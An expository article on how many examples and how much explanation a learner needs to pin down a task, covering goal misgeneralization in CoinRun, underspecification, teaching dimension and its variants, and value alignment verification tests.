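# How much explanation and how many examples it takes to specify a task

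## What does it mean to pin down a task?

The two basic ways to convey a task to a person or a machine are to show some cases done correctly and to say something about how to do them. Most instruction mixes the two. A bank gives a new clerk a page of guidance and a folder of past decisions. A programmer who wants a language model to sort customer emails writes a sentence or two and pastes in a few emails already sorted. Computer scientists, statisticians, psychologists and philosophers have all asked how much of each a learner needs, mostly without using one another's terms.

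A *task* is a rule that assigns the right output to every possible input, including inputs the learner has not been shown. An *example* is one input together with its right output. When the output is behaviour, such as a reply or a series of moves, the example is called a *demonstration*. An *explanation* is any statement about the task other than an example, such as a rule, a description, a note about what matters, or a reason. Specifying a task is difficult mostly because examples cover only a few of the possible inputs, so something else has to determine the right outputs for the rest.

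### Two rules for one filter

A message filter must decide whether to flag each incoming message. Ten yes/no features describe a message, such as whether the sender is unknown and whether there is a link, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages. The filter's owner intends the rule "flag if the sender is unknown" and teaches it with examples from last month's mail, in which unknown senders nearly always include a link and known senders hardly ever do. If one message in a hundred breaks this pattern, a random batch of fifty examples has about a 60 percent chance of containing no exception (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). In such a batch, the messages with links are exactly the ones from unknown senders, so the rule "flag if there is a link" also gives the right output on all fifty.

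A task is *consistent* with some examples if it gives the right output on all of them, so both rules are consistent with this batch. The *hypothesis class* is the set of tasks that the learner treats as possible. *Task ambiguity* means that more than one of those tasks is consistent with everything the learner has received. A *rival task* is an unintended one that fits the examples, as the link rule does here. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) defines task ambiguity in much the same way and distinguishes it from ambiguity in the input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task of finding whom "her" refers to is clear, but the sentence lacks the information to do it.

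The two rules for the filter part ways only on messages that the batch does not contain:

| Sender | Link | Intended rule | Rival rule | In the batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | yes | flag | flag | yes |
| known | no | pass | pass | yes |
| unknown | no | flag | pass | no |
| known | yes | pass | flag | no |

Each row stands for 256 of the 1,024 possible messages, so the rules disagree on half of them. Yet a filter that has learned the link rule will score about 99 percent on further mail from the same month. It will make many more errors when the mail changes, for instance when colleagues start to share documents by link. One well-chosen example, a message from a stranger with no link, marked "flag", would have ruled out the link rule. In the mathematics of teaching, the teaching dimension measures how few such examples can be enough to pin down a rule.

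### The agent that ran past the coin

In a case documented in 2021, a small game-playing network learned a different task from the one intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin brings the only reward. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour towards whatever earns reward. The intended task was to get the coin, but going to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random reachable places, the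 agent still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The coin often lies in such an agent's path, so how often the agent picks it up is a poor guide to what it has learned. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent had learned more directly by making the wall at the end of the level permeable, so that an agent heading for the wall would stop there and an agent heading right would pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The same training levels had led two parts of one system to learn different tasks, moving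 right and reaching the wall.

Better examples largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. Both changes added levels where getting the coin takes different moves from running to the end.

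Predicting which rival reading a learner will adopt is harder. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 different training sequences with coloured shapes in mazes, and those agents tended to favour shape over colour. The examples in such experiments fit both readings equally well, so the preference must come from the network, the training method, or what the agent learned earlier.

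*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that the problem does not show up in tests on held-out data, which is data of the same kind that developers keep back from training. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on such data. In one experiment, 50 image classifiers differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. On held-out photographs, they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a spread of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the spread grew to 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on the clean photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which also differed only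 in the seed, likewise diverged on images from a type of camera absent from their training. Misleading training data should have made identically trained models go wrong in the same way, but these went wrong in different ways. This suggests that the data allowed several ways of handling unfamiliar images and the random seed determined which one each model learned.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a learner needs to perform as desired. For example, photographs of birds mostly show nature in the background and photographs of cars mostly show streets, so a classifier can get the labels right from the background alone. It lacks the information that the labels refer to the shape of the object. A person can state this in one sentence, but no general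 principle supplies it, because preferring colour or texture over shape would be sensible for reading traffic signs.

### Four kinds of explanation

The most direct explanation states the rule, such as "flag a message if the sender is unknown." A learner that understands and trusts the rule needs no examples, though some philosophers have long doubted that words can ever specify a rule completely.

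Another kind of explanation gives only the relevant features, as in "only the sender matters." That leaves four possible rules, which are to flag messages from strangers, from acquaintances, from everyone or from no one. Two examples, one from each sort of sender, are enough to identify the right one. Russell (1986) worked out the logic of such statements in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*. A traveller in Italy who hears the first Italian she meets speak Italian concludes that all Italians speak it, but when she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. She already knew that nationality determines language: if two people share a nationality and one of them speaks a certain language, so does the other. Given that premise, a single example proves the general rule. The premise does not itself contain the rule, since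 it is equally true of Italians and Danes and mentions no particular language.

An explanation may also describe the family the rule belongs to, for example by saying that the filter flags a message when one particular feature is present. Ten rules fit that description, including both the sender rule and the link rule, so the explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the fifty messages by itself. But it does make further examples more informative. A flagged message with an unknown sender and none of the other nine features would then eliminate every rule except the intended one.

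Finally, a teacher can give the reason for the rule, for example that people have been losing money to strangers who pose as their bank. This mentions neither the filter's features nor the form of the rule. A learner who knows that a stranger can cheat people without a link, and that links from friends are mostly harmless, can work out that the sender is what matters. A learner without that knowledge gets little from the reason. Researchers in the 1980s built programs around this kind of inference. *Explanation-Based Generalization*, by Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, contrasted it with the usual practice of generalising from many examples without knowledge of the domain. *Explanation-based learning* describes how such programs work out why a particular example is an instance of a concept and turn the result into a rule for recognising further instances. Russell objected that such a program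 must already hold a theory strong enough to prove the rule, and that the example only directs the program to that rule. To reach "Italians speak Italian", it would have to derive the vocabulary and grammar of Italian from facts about Italy. A learner therefore needs more knowledge to use a reason than to use the name of a feature. Interest in reasons has nevertheless revived. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough to train its model Claude, and that teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others was among its best methods.

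### Pinned down relative to what?

Examples can make explanations unnecessary, but only if they cover every possible input. Suppose the filter treats every conceivable rule as possible. Each of the 1,024 messages can be flagged or not, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. Each new example halves the number of rules left. After 1,000 different messages, 2²⁴ rules remain, which is more than 16 million. For each of the 24 unseen messages, exactly half of these rules flag it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs observed, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions are consistent with the observations. At any unobserved input, the same number of these functions, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹, give each of the k outputs.

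The same holds for a learner that uses probabilities. Its *prior* is the probability it assigns to each task before it sees any examples. If the prior is uniform over all functions, then after any number of examples each output at an unseen input still has probability 1/k, so the learner has only memorised the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that a uniform prior in effect assumes that learning is impossible, even though it looks neutral. They argue that many standard learning algorithms take both data and a hypothesis class as inputs, and that we can only expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to the class it is given.

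When the class of possible tasks is narrower, a few examples can pin down the task completely, but which task they pin down depends on the class. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone guesses that 0 goes to 0, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits the three examples, and it sends 0 to 9. If the class consists of the straight lines a₁x + a₀, the first two examples are enough to pin down f(x) = x. If it consists of the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, the same two examples pin down the cubic above. Both classes contain 361 functions, so their size gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

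Appealing to simplicity does not remove the dependence, because what counts as simple varies with the vocabulary. A textbook section, artint.info's *7.6 Limitations*, describes the same eight inputs first by three yes/no features, x, y and z, and then by three other features computed from them. "An odd number of x, y and z are true" is an awkward rule in the original vocabulary but a single feature in the new one, where y becomes awkward to express. Ebtekar and colleagues hold that a general-purpose learner still needs a universal preference, and they propose one for short programs, which can use all the information already available. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a learner needs only a choice of class for each application, not a universal preference. A teacher does not have to settle this dispute, since on either view the teacher must account for the class or prior the learner brings.

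Even the right class of model may not be enough. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious, then fitted the same model to the early case counts. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give 0.2. Parameter pairs with identical fits to the early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

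For a learner with a prior over tasks, pinning down is a matter of degree, and a task is pinned down when the learner gives it nearly all the probability. Suppose the filter starts with the link rule three times as probable as the sender rule. A correctly labelled message on which the two rules agree supports both equally, so by Bayes' rule the ratio stays at three to one however many such messages the filter sees. A message on which the rules disagree changes the ratio. An explanation can change it too, so one can try to express the explanation's value as a number of examples.

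*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model in which such a prior visibly reduced accuracy. In the deliberately artificial set-up, every multiple-choice question carried the label A or B, and the questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers first trained the model to imitate two invented characters: Alice, who answers correctly under A and refuses under B, and Bob, who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers under A only. Accuracy under A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy under B fell from 40 percent to zero. Answering correctly under both labels would have earned the same reward as imitating Alice, but the first stage of training had given that policy hardly any probability, and the rewards could not distinguish the two policies however many questions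 labelled A were used.

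## How few well-chosen examples can single out one task?

One well-chosen message can distinguish the sender rule from the link rule when fifty messages from last month's mail cannot, so a teacher who chooses the examples may need far fewer than one who uses whatever arrives. Computer scientists have worked out the minimum number for many kinds of task, and it depends heavily on what else the learner considers possible.

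A *teaching set* for a task is a set of examples with which no other task in the hypothesis class is consistent. The *teaching dimension* of a task is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is that of its hardest task. In symbols, for a task c in a class C:

TD(c) = min { |T| : T is a teaching set for c }

TD(C) = max { TD(c) : c in C }

Goldman and Kearns (1992) gave this definition in *On the Complexity of Teaching* and credited it to Manfred Warmuth. Two other groups reached the same idea independently. Shinohara and Miyano (1991) wrote about finding a "minimum key", and Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992), in *On Exact Specification by Examples*, called the size of the smallest teaching set a task's "specification number".

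The definition assumes only that the learner discards every task that gives a wrong output on any example. Goldman and Kearns wanted to prevent the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as showing the 417th message to mean the 417th rule, whatever the message's label. Learners that reason about why the teacher chose an example can identify the task from fewer examples.

### One rule in five classes

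Suppose the learner knows that the filter flags a message exactly when one particular feature is present, but not which feature. One flagged message with only that feature is then enough to identify the rule, so the teaching dimension of this class is 1. Random examples also do fairly well if the features are independent and each is present half the time. Each of the nine rival rules matches the filter on a random message with probability 1/2, and on eight random messages with probability 1/256, so the chance that any of them matches on all eight is at most 9/256, or about 3.5 percent. Random examples do much worse on last month's mail, where the sender and link rules agree on 99 messages in a hundred. It takes 299 random messages from that mail to bring the chance that the link rule still fits below 5 percent.

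If the learner treats every function of the ten features as possible, choosing examples carefully doesn't reduce the number needed, because the only teaching set is all 1,024 messages.

Many useful classes lie in between. One consists of the rules that flag a message when it has every feature on some list. Goldman and Kearns proved that singling out a rule with r of the n possible features on its list takes exactly min(r + 1, n) examples. Suppose the filter should flag messages that come from an unknown sender, contain a link and ask for money. The teacher first shows a message with only those three features, marked "flag", which excludes every rule that requires any other feature. The teacher then shows three versions of that message marked "pass", each with a different one of the three features removed, which proves that the rule requires all three.

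A shorter lesson would fail. Every message marked "pass" lacks at least one of the three required features. If there were only two such messages, a rival rule could take one required feature that each message lacks and require only those. It would pass both messages and still flag everything marked "flag", since those messages have all three features. The teacher also needs a flagged message, because otherwise the rule that requires all ten features would fit. The only exception is when the intended rule itself requires all ten, in which case ten messages marked "pass" are enough.

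If rules may also require some features to be absent, the number of examples needed rises to min(r + 2, n + 1), because the teacher needs a second flagged message with every irrelevant feature switched. This class of rules is almost 58 times as large as the previous one, but its hardest rule takes only one more example.

The table follows the rule "flag if the sender is unknown" through these classes and one more, with ten features throughout.

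| The filter flags a message when... | Rules in the class | Examples needed for the sender rule | Examples needed for the hardest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| one particular feature is present | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| all features on a list are present | 1,024 | 2 | 10 |
| listed features are present and others absent | 59,049 | 3 | 11 |
| a weighted score exceeds a threshold | fewer than 2⁸⁵ | 1,024 | 1,024 |
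| (any function) | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The fourth row concerns *threshold functions*. Each feature has a positive or negative weight, and the filter flags a message when the weights of its features add up to more than some threshold. Every threshold function of n features needs at least n + 1 examples, which makes 11 for the filter. In *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*, Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018) trace this result to a 1965 book by Hu. Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor showed in 1995 that n + 1 examples are enough for "nested" functions, which depend on every feature and can settle the output by checking the features one at a time. The three conjectured that every other threshold function needs more than n + 1, but Lozin and colleagues found counterexamples for every n from 4 upwards. With four features, one counterexample is "flag if the first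 is present together with the second or third, or if the second, third and fourth are all present", which needs only five examples.

The sender rule needs so many examples among threshold functions because it ignores nine of the features. For any message M from an unknown sender, a rival threshold function can give 10 points for an unknown sender and 1 point for each of the other nine features on which a message differs from M, and flag everything above 10 points. (Giving a point for a missing feature is equivalent to using a negative weight and a lower threshold.) M scores 10 and is not flagged. Every other message from an unknown sender scores at least 11, and no message from a known sender scores more than 9, so the rival differs from the sender rule only on M. A similar rival exists for each message from a known sender, so the teacher must include every message. But if someone tells the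 learner that the filter responds to the presence of one particular feature, one example is enough.

Something similar happens when a rule offers alternatives. Suppose the filter should flag any message that has all three features from at least one of three separate groups. If the learner knows that there are at most three alternatives, twelve examples suffice: for each group, one flagged message with only those features and three near misses. A learner that allows any number of alternatives might add some that mix features from different groups. To rule those out, the teacher has to show 27 messages that each lack one feature from every group. With the three flagged messages, that makes 30 examples. Goldman and Kearns stress that their bound for such rules holds only if the learner knows the number of alternatives. They also describe a model by Jackson and Tomkins in which the teacher states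 a number like this as "trusted information", an early formal mixture of explanation and examples. Without a limit, the number of examples soon becomes impractical. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that even short rules built from "and" and "or" can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Chosen examples and random ones

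The usual measure of how many random examples a class needs is its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, give a standard version of the result. Let d be the VC dimension and m the number of random examples. If

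2(2m + 1)ᵈ (1 − ε/4)ᵐ < δ,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that is consistent with the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of further inputs from the same source. For d = 1, an error of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, 411 examples are enough, however many inputs there are.

Teaching a rule exactly with chosen examples can take more examples than learning it approximately from random ones, and the two measures can differ by any amount in either direction. For example, n inputs can have n + 1 rules, with n rules that each flag a different single input and one that flags nothing. No rule flags two inputs, so the VC dimension is 1. To teach the rule that flags nothing, the teacher must exclude the n other rules, and each example excludes only one of them. With a million inputs, teaching this rule exactly takes a million chosen examples, while 411 random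 ones give a learner that is probably at least 90 percent accurate. The gap arises because the random standard allows small errors, such as wrongly flagging one input in a million, and the exact standard allows none.

The random standard also has a weakness, because it covers only inputs from the same source as the examples. On last month's mail, even the link rule easily meets a 10 percent target.

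A single hard task can also determine the teaching dimension of a whole class. Removing "flag nothing" lowers the class's teaching dimension from n to 1, because each remaining rule flags an input that no other rule flags. Goldman and Kearns proved that this happens whenever a class has the largest teaching dimension possible for its size, |C| − 1. To get around the problem, they suggest teaching an easy task close to the hard one and then listing the inputs on which the two differ.

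For the opposite case, Goldman and Kearns constructed a class in which one example identifies any task. Such a class can have 1,024 rules that between them label ten ordinary messages in every possible way, so that the VC dimension is 10. It also has 1,024 artificial inputs, one for each rule, that only that rule flags. One flagged artificial input identifies the whole rule, including its output on ten messages that the learner has never seen. The example works as a name for the rule, so the teacher is in effect giving an explanation in the form of an example. The definition of a teaching set rules out codes that ignore the labels, but it allows this, because the hypothesis class itself ties each name to a rule.

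In some classes of rules, the teacher hardly needs to choose the examples. One such class contains 1,024 rules of the form "flag if an odd number of the features on this list are present". Goldman and Kearns's result for classes of this type implies that any example that excludes one of the remaining rivals excludes at least half of them, so ten examples are enough as long as each one excludes at least one rival.

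A learner that chooses which examples to have labelled still needs at least as many labels as the teaching dimension in the worst case, because the labelled examples that settle the task are themselves a teaching set. The same limit applies to a common method of generating programs automatically, in which a synthesiser proposes a program, a checker returns an input on which it fails, and the two repeat this until no failure remains. Jha and Seshia (2015) proved in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that, for a finite class of programs, the checker must supply at least as many failing inputs as the teaching dimension.

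### Learners with a built-in preference

Suppose the filter flags messages above a certain length. If the cut-off is a whole number of words, the teacher needs at most two examples, one on each side of it. If the cut-off can be any real number, infinitely many cut-offs fit between any two examples, and no finite teaching set exists. Moran and colleagues show that this also holds when the cut-off must be a fraction, even though the VC dimension is still 1.

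Most learning algorithms in use choose one task that fits the examples rather than keeping a list of all that do. A support vector machine, for instance, puts the cut-off midway between the nearest examples on either side, so two examples on opposite sides of the intended cut-off and equally far from it are enough to teach the machine that cut-off exactly. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of learning a cut-off. The error shrinks roughly as 1/n with n random examples and roughly as 1/2ⁿ with n well-chosen questions from the learner, while a teacher needs only two examples.

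*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) extended the analysis to learners that compute a weighted sum of many features. These learners pick the weights θ that minimise the total loss on the examples plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², which favours small weights. For any number of features, a teacher needs two examples to teach an SVM or a logistic regression the right boundary between "flag" and "pass", or one if the sum has no constant term.

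Teaching the exact weights θ* can take more examples. An SVM with no constant term needs λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up, so it needs nine if λ = 1 and the squares of the target weights add up to 9. The penalty acts as a prior in favour of small weights, and each example can offset only a limited amount of it, because an example has no further effect once the SVM classifies it by a safe margin. Ridge regression, which predicts a number, doesn't limit an example's effect in this way, so it needs only one example, or two with a constant term.

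Liu and Zhu's teacher needs only two examples, whereas threshold functions of ten features require 11 to 1,024. Part of the difference is that their teacher may construct any input, including ones with fractional features. The rest comes from the learner's preference, which the teacher can exploit only by knowing the algorithm and the size of the penalty. Knowing both is realistic for an SVM but much less realistic for a large neural network. In the maze experiments, some agents favoured colour and others favoured shape, which suggests that a lesson designed for one network could easily mislead another.

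### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Finding a smallest teaching set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each example "covers" the rivals it excludes, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover them all. Set cover is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. A simple shortcut is the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the example that excludes the most remaining rivals. It can choose more examples than necessary even in small cases. Suppose there are six rivals, and example A excludes numbers 1 to 4, example B excludes 1, 3 and 5, and example C excludes 2, 4 and 6. The greedy method starts with A and then still needs both B and C, although B and C alone would have been enough. Goldman and Kearns cite a proof by Chvátal that the greedy set is larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

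This guarantee assumes that the teacher can go through the rivals one by one, which is impossible for a class the size of the threshold functions. A short description of the class does not always help. Servedio proved that even computing the length of the shortest lesson is NP-hard for rules that flag a message when two weighted scores both exceed their thresholds. Ganian, Khazaliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, found that the corresponding number for a more sophisticated kind of learner is NP-hard to compute even when it is only 2. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether the teaching dimension of an infinite class is finite.

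Theorists also use greedy construction to prove that every class contains at least one task that is easy to teach. The procedure starts with no target task. At each step it adds the labelled example that leaves the fewest possible tasks, and it stops when one is left. It needs at most about log₂|C| examples, because on any input where the remaining tasks disagree, one of the two labels keeps at most half of them. Theorists had hoped for a bound proportional to the VC dimension d, regardless of the size of the class, but the best general bound they had proved by 2025 was of order d².

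Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, showed that the simplest greedy procedure can miss a small teaching set. Their tasks are rectangles in the plane, with VC dimension at most 4, arranged in levels so that each level has more than twice as many rectangles as all the lower levels together. The greedy choice is always an example that removes only the top level. The procedure therefore removes the levels one at a time and uses a number of examples proportional to log|C|, even though some rectangle in the class has a small teaching set. Adding examples in small blocks helps, but for block sizes up to a certain fraction of d, the number of examples can still grow with log log|C|. These results show that the number of rivals an example excludes immediately can be a poor guide to its value in combination with others. They do not show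 that a greedy teacher with a fixed target does badly.

### Using a teaching set as a test

A teacher can also use a teaching set as a test by hiding the labels and asking the learner for them. If the learner's rule belongs to the hypothesis class and the learner labels every example correctly, its rule must be the intended one.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for robots in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot exactly aligned if everything it does is optimal under the person's reward function, the rule that scores each state of the world. They assume that the robot acts rationally on some reward function of its own, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. Each comparison between a right action and a wrong one then puts one linear constraint on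 the robot's weights. If the weights satisfy all the constraints, the robot is aligned, and the tester can drop any constraint that the others imply.

In one example, a robot crosses a small grid where it gains 50 points for reaching a green goal square, loses 1 for each white square and loses 50 for each blue water square. Two questions are enough to verify any robot of the assumed kind. One checks that it prefers going to the goal over wandering across more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to water. If the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, two environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. Working out the robot's reward function from such observations would take more observations as the number of states grew.

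These guarantees depend on the kind of question. When the tester can only watch which action the robot takes in chosen states, no test can give certainty, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in that state. People usually cannot write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences between pairs of simulated car journeys. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, one test of six questions, reduced from 100 preferences, classified every robot correctly. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72 percent accurate.

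Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by noting that the features can be arbitrarily complex, that newer methods let a robot detect when it lacks a feature and ask about it, and that a test with approximate features may still be useful. But a robot that responds to something outside the tester's list can pass and still go wrong. Suppose the robot on the grid also values seashells, and neither question involves a route with shells. It will answer both correctly and may then walk into the water to collect some. The one-message test for the sender rule fails in the same way if the filter has learned to flag strangers only when they send no link. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues could design a test to separate "move right" from "reach the wall" because they had thought of both.

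## How much is saved when the learner knows it is being taught?

The teaching dimension assumes a learner that ignores that someone chose the examples. That is why "flag nothing" takes a million examples to teach when each rival rule flags exactly one of a million inputs. Suppose instead that the learner knows the teacher wants to be brief, and the teacher shows two inputs marked "pass" and stops. If the rule flagged one input, the teacher could have shown that input alone. So the learner can conclude that the rule flags nothing without seeing the other 999,998 inputs.

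### Inference or private code?

A teacher and learner who can agree on anything in advance hardly need to reason, because they can use a numbering code in which message 417 stands for rule 417. Theorists call this *collusion*. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) points out that nobody has a general definition of collusion, but most of the field uses a condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996 to rule it out. The teacher's examples must be labelled correctly, and a learner that identifies a rule from them must still identify that rule after seeing any further examples that the rule labels correctly.

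The numbering code fails this condition. Suppose rules 12 and 417 both pass messages 12 and 417, and the learner sees both messages marked "pass". It has the whole lesson for rule 417 plus one more correct example, so it must answer 417. By the same argument it must answer 12, but it can't give both answers.

Two rules *clash* if each fits the other's lesson. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that a set of lessons can meet Goldman and Mathias's condition exactly when no two rules clash. The numbering code shows why a clash violates the condition. If no rules clash, the learner can look for a rule that fits all the examples it has seen and whose own lesson is among them. It will never find more than one, because two such rules would clash.

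### Teaching the easy rules first

*Recursive teaching* gives the learner an order in which to consider the rules. The teacher finds the rules with the smallest teaching sets, assigns them those sets and removes them from the class, then repeats this with the remaining rules until none are left. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest set assigned. A learner that knows the order picks the rule that left the class last among those that fit the examples. This works because each assigned set excludes every other rule that was still in the class when the teacher assigned it.

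With n inputs, each rule that flags a single input can be taught with one example, so the first round removes all n of these rules. Only "flag nothing" remains, and it needs no examples. The largest number of examples that any rule in the class needs therefore falls from n to 1.

Mansouri and Zilles (2022), in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*, work through a class that takes more rounds. It has 13 rules on five inputs, and "flag nothing" at first takes all five inputs to teach, because for each input there is a rule that flags only that one. The rounds go as follows:

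| Round | Rules that leave | Examples for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only rule that flags input 5 | 1 |
| 2 | three rules that flag input 4 and one other input | 2 |
| 3 | the rule that flags only input 4 | 1 |
| 4 | the remaining eight rules | 3 |

The rule in round 3 would have needed four examples at the start. The last eight rules label inputs 1 to 3 in every possible way, so none is easier to teach than the others. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 3.

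The saving can be large when the message filter flags every message that has all the features on some list. A cautious learner of the list "unknown sender, link, request for money" needs a flagged message with just those features and three near misses. In recursive teaching, shorter lists are removed from the class first, so the flagged message is enough by itself. The learner picks the longest list that fits, reasoning that if the filter required less, the teacher would have shown a message with fewer features. One example then teaches any of the 1,024 rules, whereas a cautious learner needs ten for the hardest.

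*Preference-based teaching*, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets teacher and learner use any ranking of the rules that contains no cycles. The learner picks the highest-ranked rule that fits the examples. The best ranking does exactly as well as recursive teaching for finite classes, and can do better for infinite ones. If the filter flags everything above a cut-off that can be any real number, no rule has a finite teaching set, so recursive teaching cannot begin. But a learner that prefers the lowest cut-off that fits needs only one example, an input exactly at the cut-off, marked "pass".

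### The least that collusion-free teaching can cost

Goldman and Mathias's condition doesn't require a ranking. Kirkpatrick and colleagues dropped the ranking and required only that no two rules clash. The *no-clash teaching dimension* is the number of examples the hardest rule then takes under the best choice of lessons. No method that meets Goldman and Mathias's condition can do better.

The class of all possible labellings shows what dropping the ranking gains. Every rule in this class needs every input under the classical definition, and recursive and preference-based teaching save nothing, because there is no easy rule to start with. No-clash teaching needs only half the inputs. For two messages, A and B, one example can teach any of the four rules:

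| Rule | Lesson | Other rule that fits this lesson | Lesson for that other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag neither | A, pass | flag only B | B, flag |
| flag only B | B, flag | flag both | A, flag |
| flag both | A, flag | flag only A | B, pass |
| flag only A | B, pass | flag neither | A, pass |

A learner that sees "A, pass" chooses "flag neither" over "flag only B", because the teacher would have shown B to teach "flag only B". Going down the table, the learner chooses neither over only B, only B over both, both over only A, and only A over neither. These choices form a circle, so no ranking can produce them.

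The teacher can divide m messages into pairs and give one example per pair, so m/2 examples, rounded up, are enough. The teacher can't do it with fewer, because if two rules differ on a single message, at least one of their lessons must include that message. Each rule differs from m others in this way, so the average lesson needs at least m/2 examples. Cooperation therefore only halves the number of examples when the hypothesis class has no structure. A filter that might follow any function of its ten features still needs 512 examples instead of 1,024.

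In the four lessons, an example about A determines how the filter treats B, though nothing about the two messages connects them. Most people would call that a code. Goldman and Mathias's condition excludes only codes that break down when more evidence arrives, so it permits this one.

### Is cooperative teaching ever much harder than learning?

Theorists would like to know whether the VC dimension, which governs learning from random examples, also limits how many chosen examples a cooperative learner needs to be exactly right. That number can apparently be far smaller than the VC dimension, since the list rules have a VC dimension of 10 and a recursive teaching dimension of 1. How far it can exceed the VC dimension is an open question.

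Recursive teaching gets expensive only if, at some stage, every remaining rule is hard to teach. Removing rules never raises the VC dimension, so it is enough to show that every class of VC dimension d contains at least one easy rule. The halving argument gives a bound of log₂|C| examples, which grows with the size of the class C. Moran and colleagues improved it to

d · 2ᵈ⁺³ · (log(4e²) + log log |C|),

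which grows far more slowly with the size of the class. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2016), in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes*, removed the size of the class altogether and proved a bound of d · 2ᵈ⁺¹. A year later Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, replaced the exponential with a quadratic, about 39.4d² − 3.6d. At d = 10, that lowers the guarantee from 20,480 examples to about 3,900. Up to d = 7, the exponential bound is actually the smaller of the two.

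Simon and Zilles asked in 2015 whether the true bound is linear in d. It cannot be d itself, because some classes, cited by Mansouri and Zilles, have a recursive teaching dimension that is 5/3 of their VC dimension. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still cited the quadratic result in November 2026. The paper's own theorem, which an AI system found autonomously, concerns the related problem of compressing a labelled dataset into a few of its examples, so it doesn't settle whether the bound for teaching is linear.

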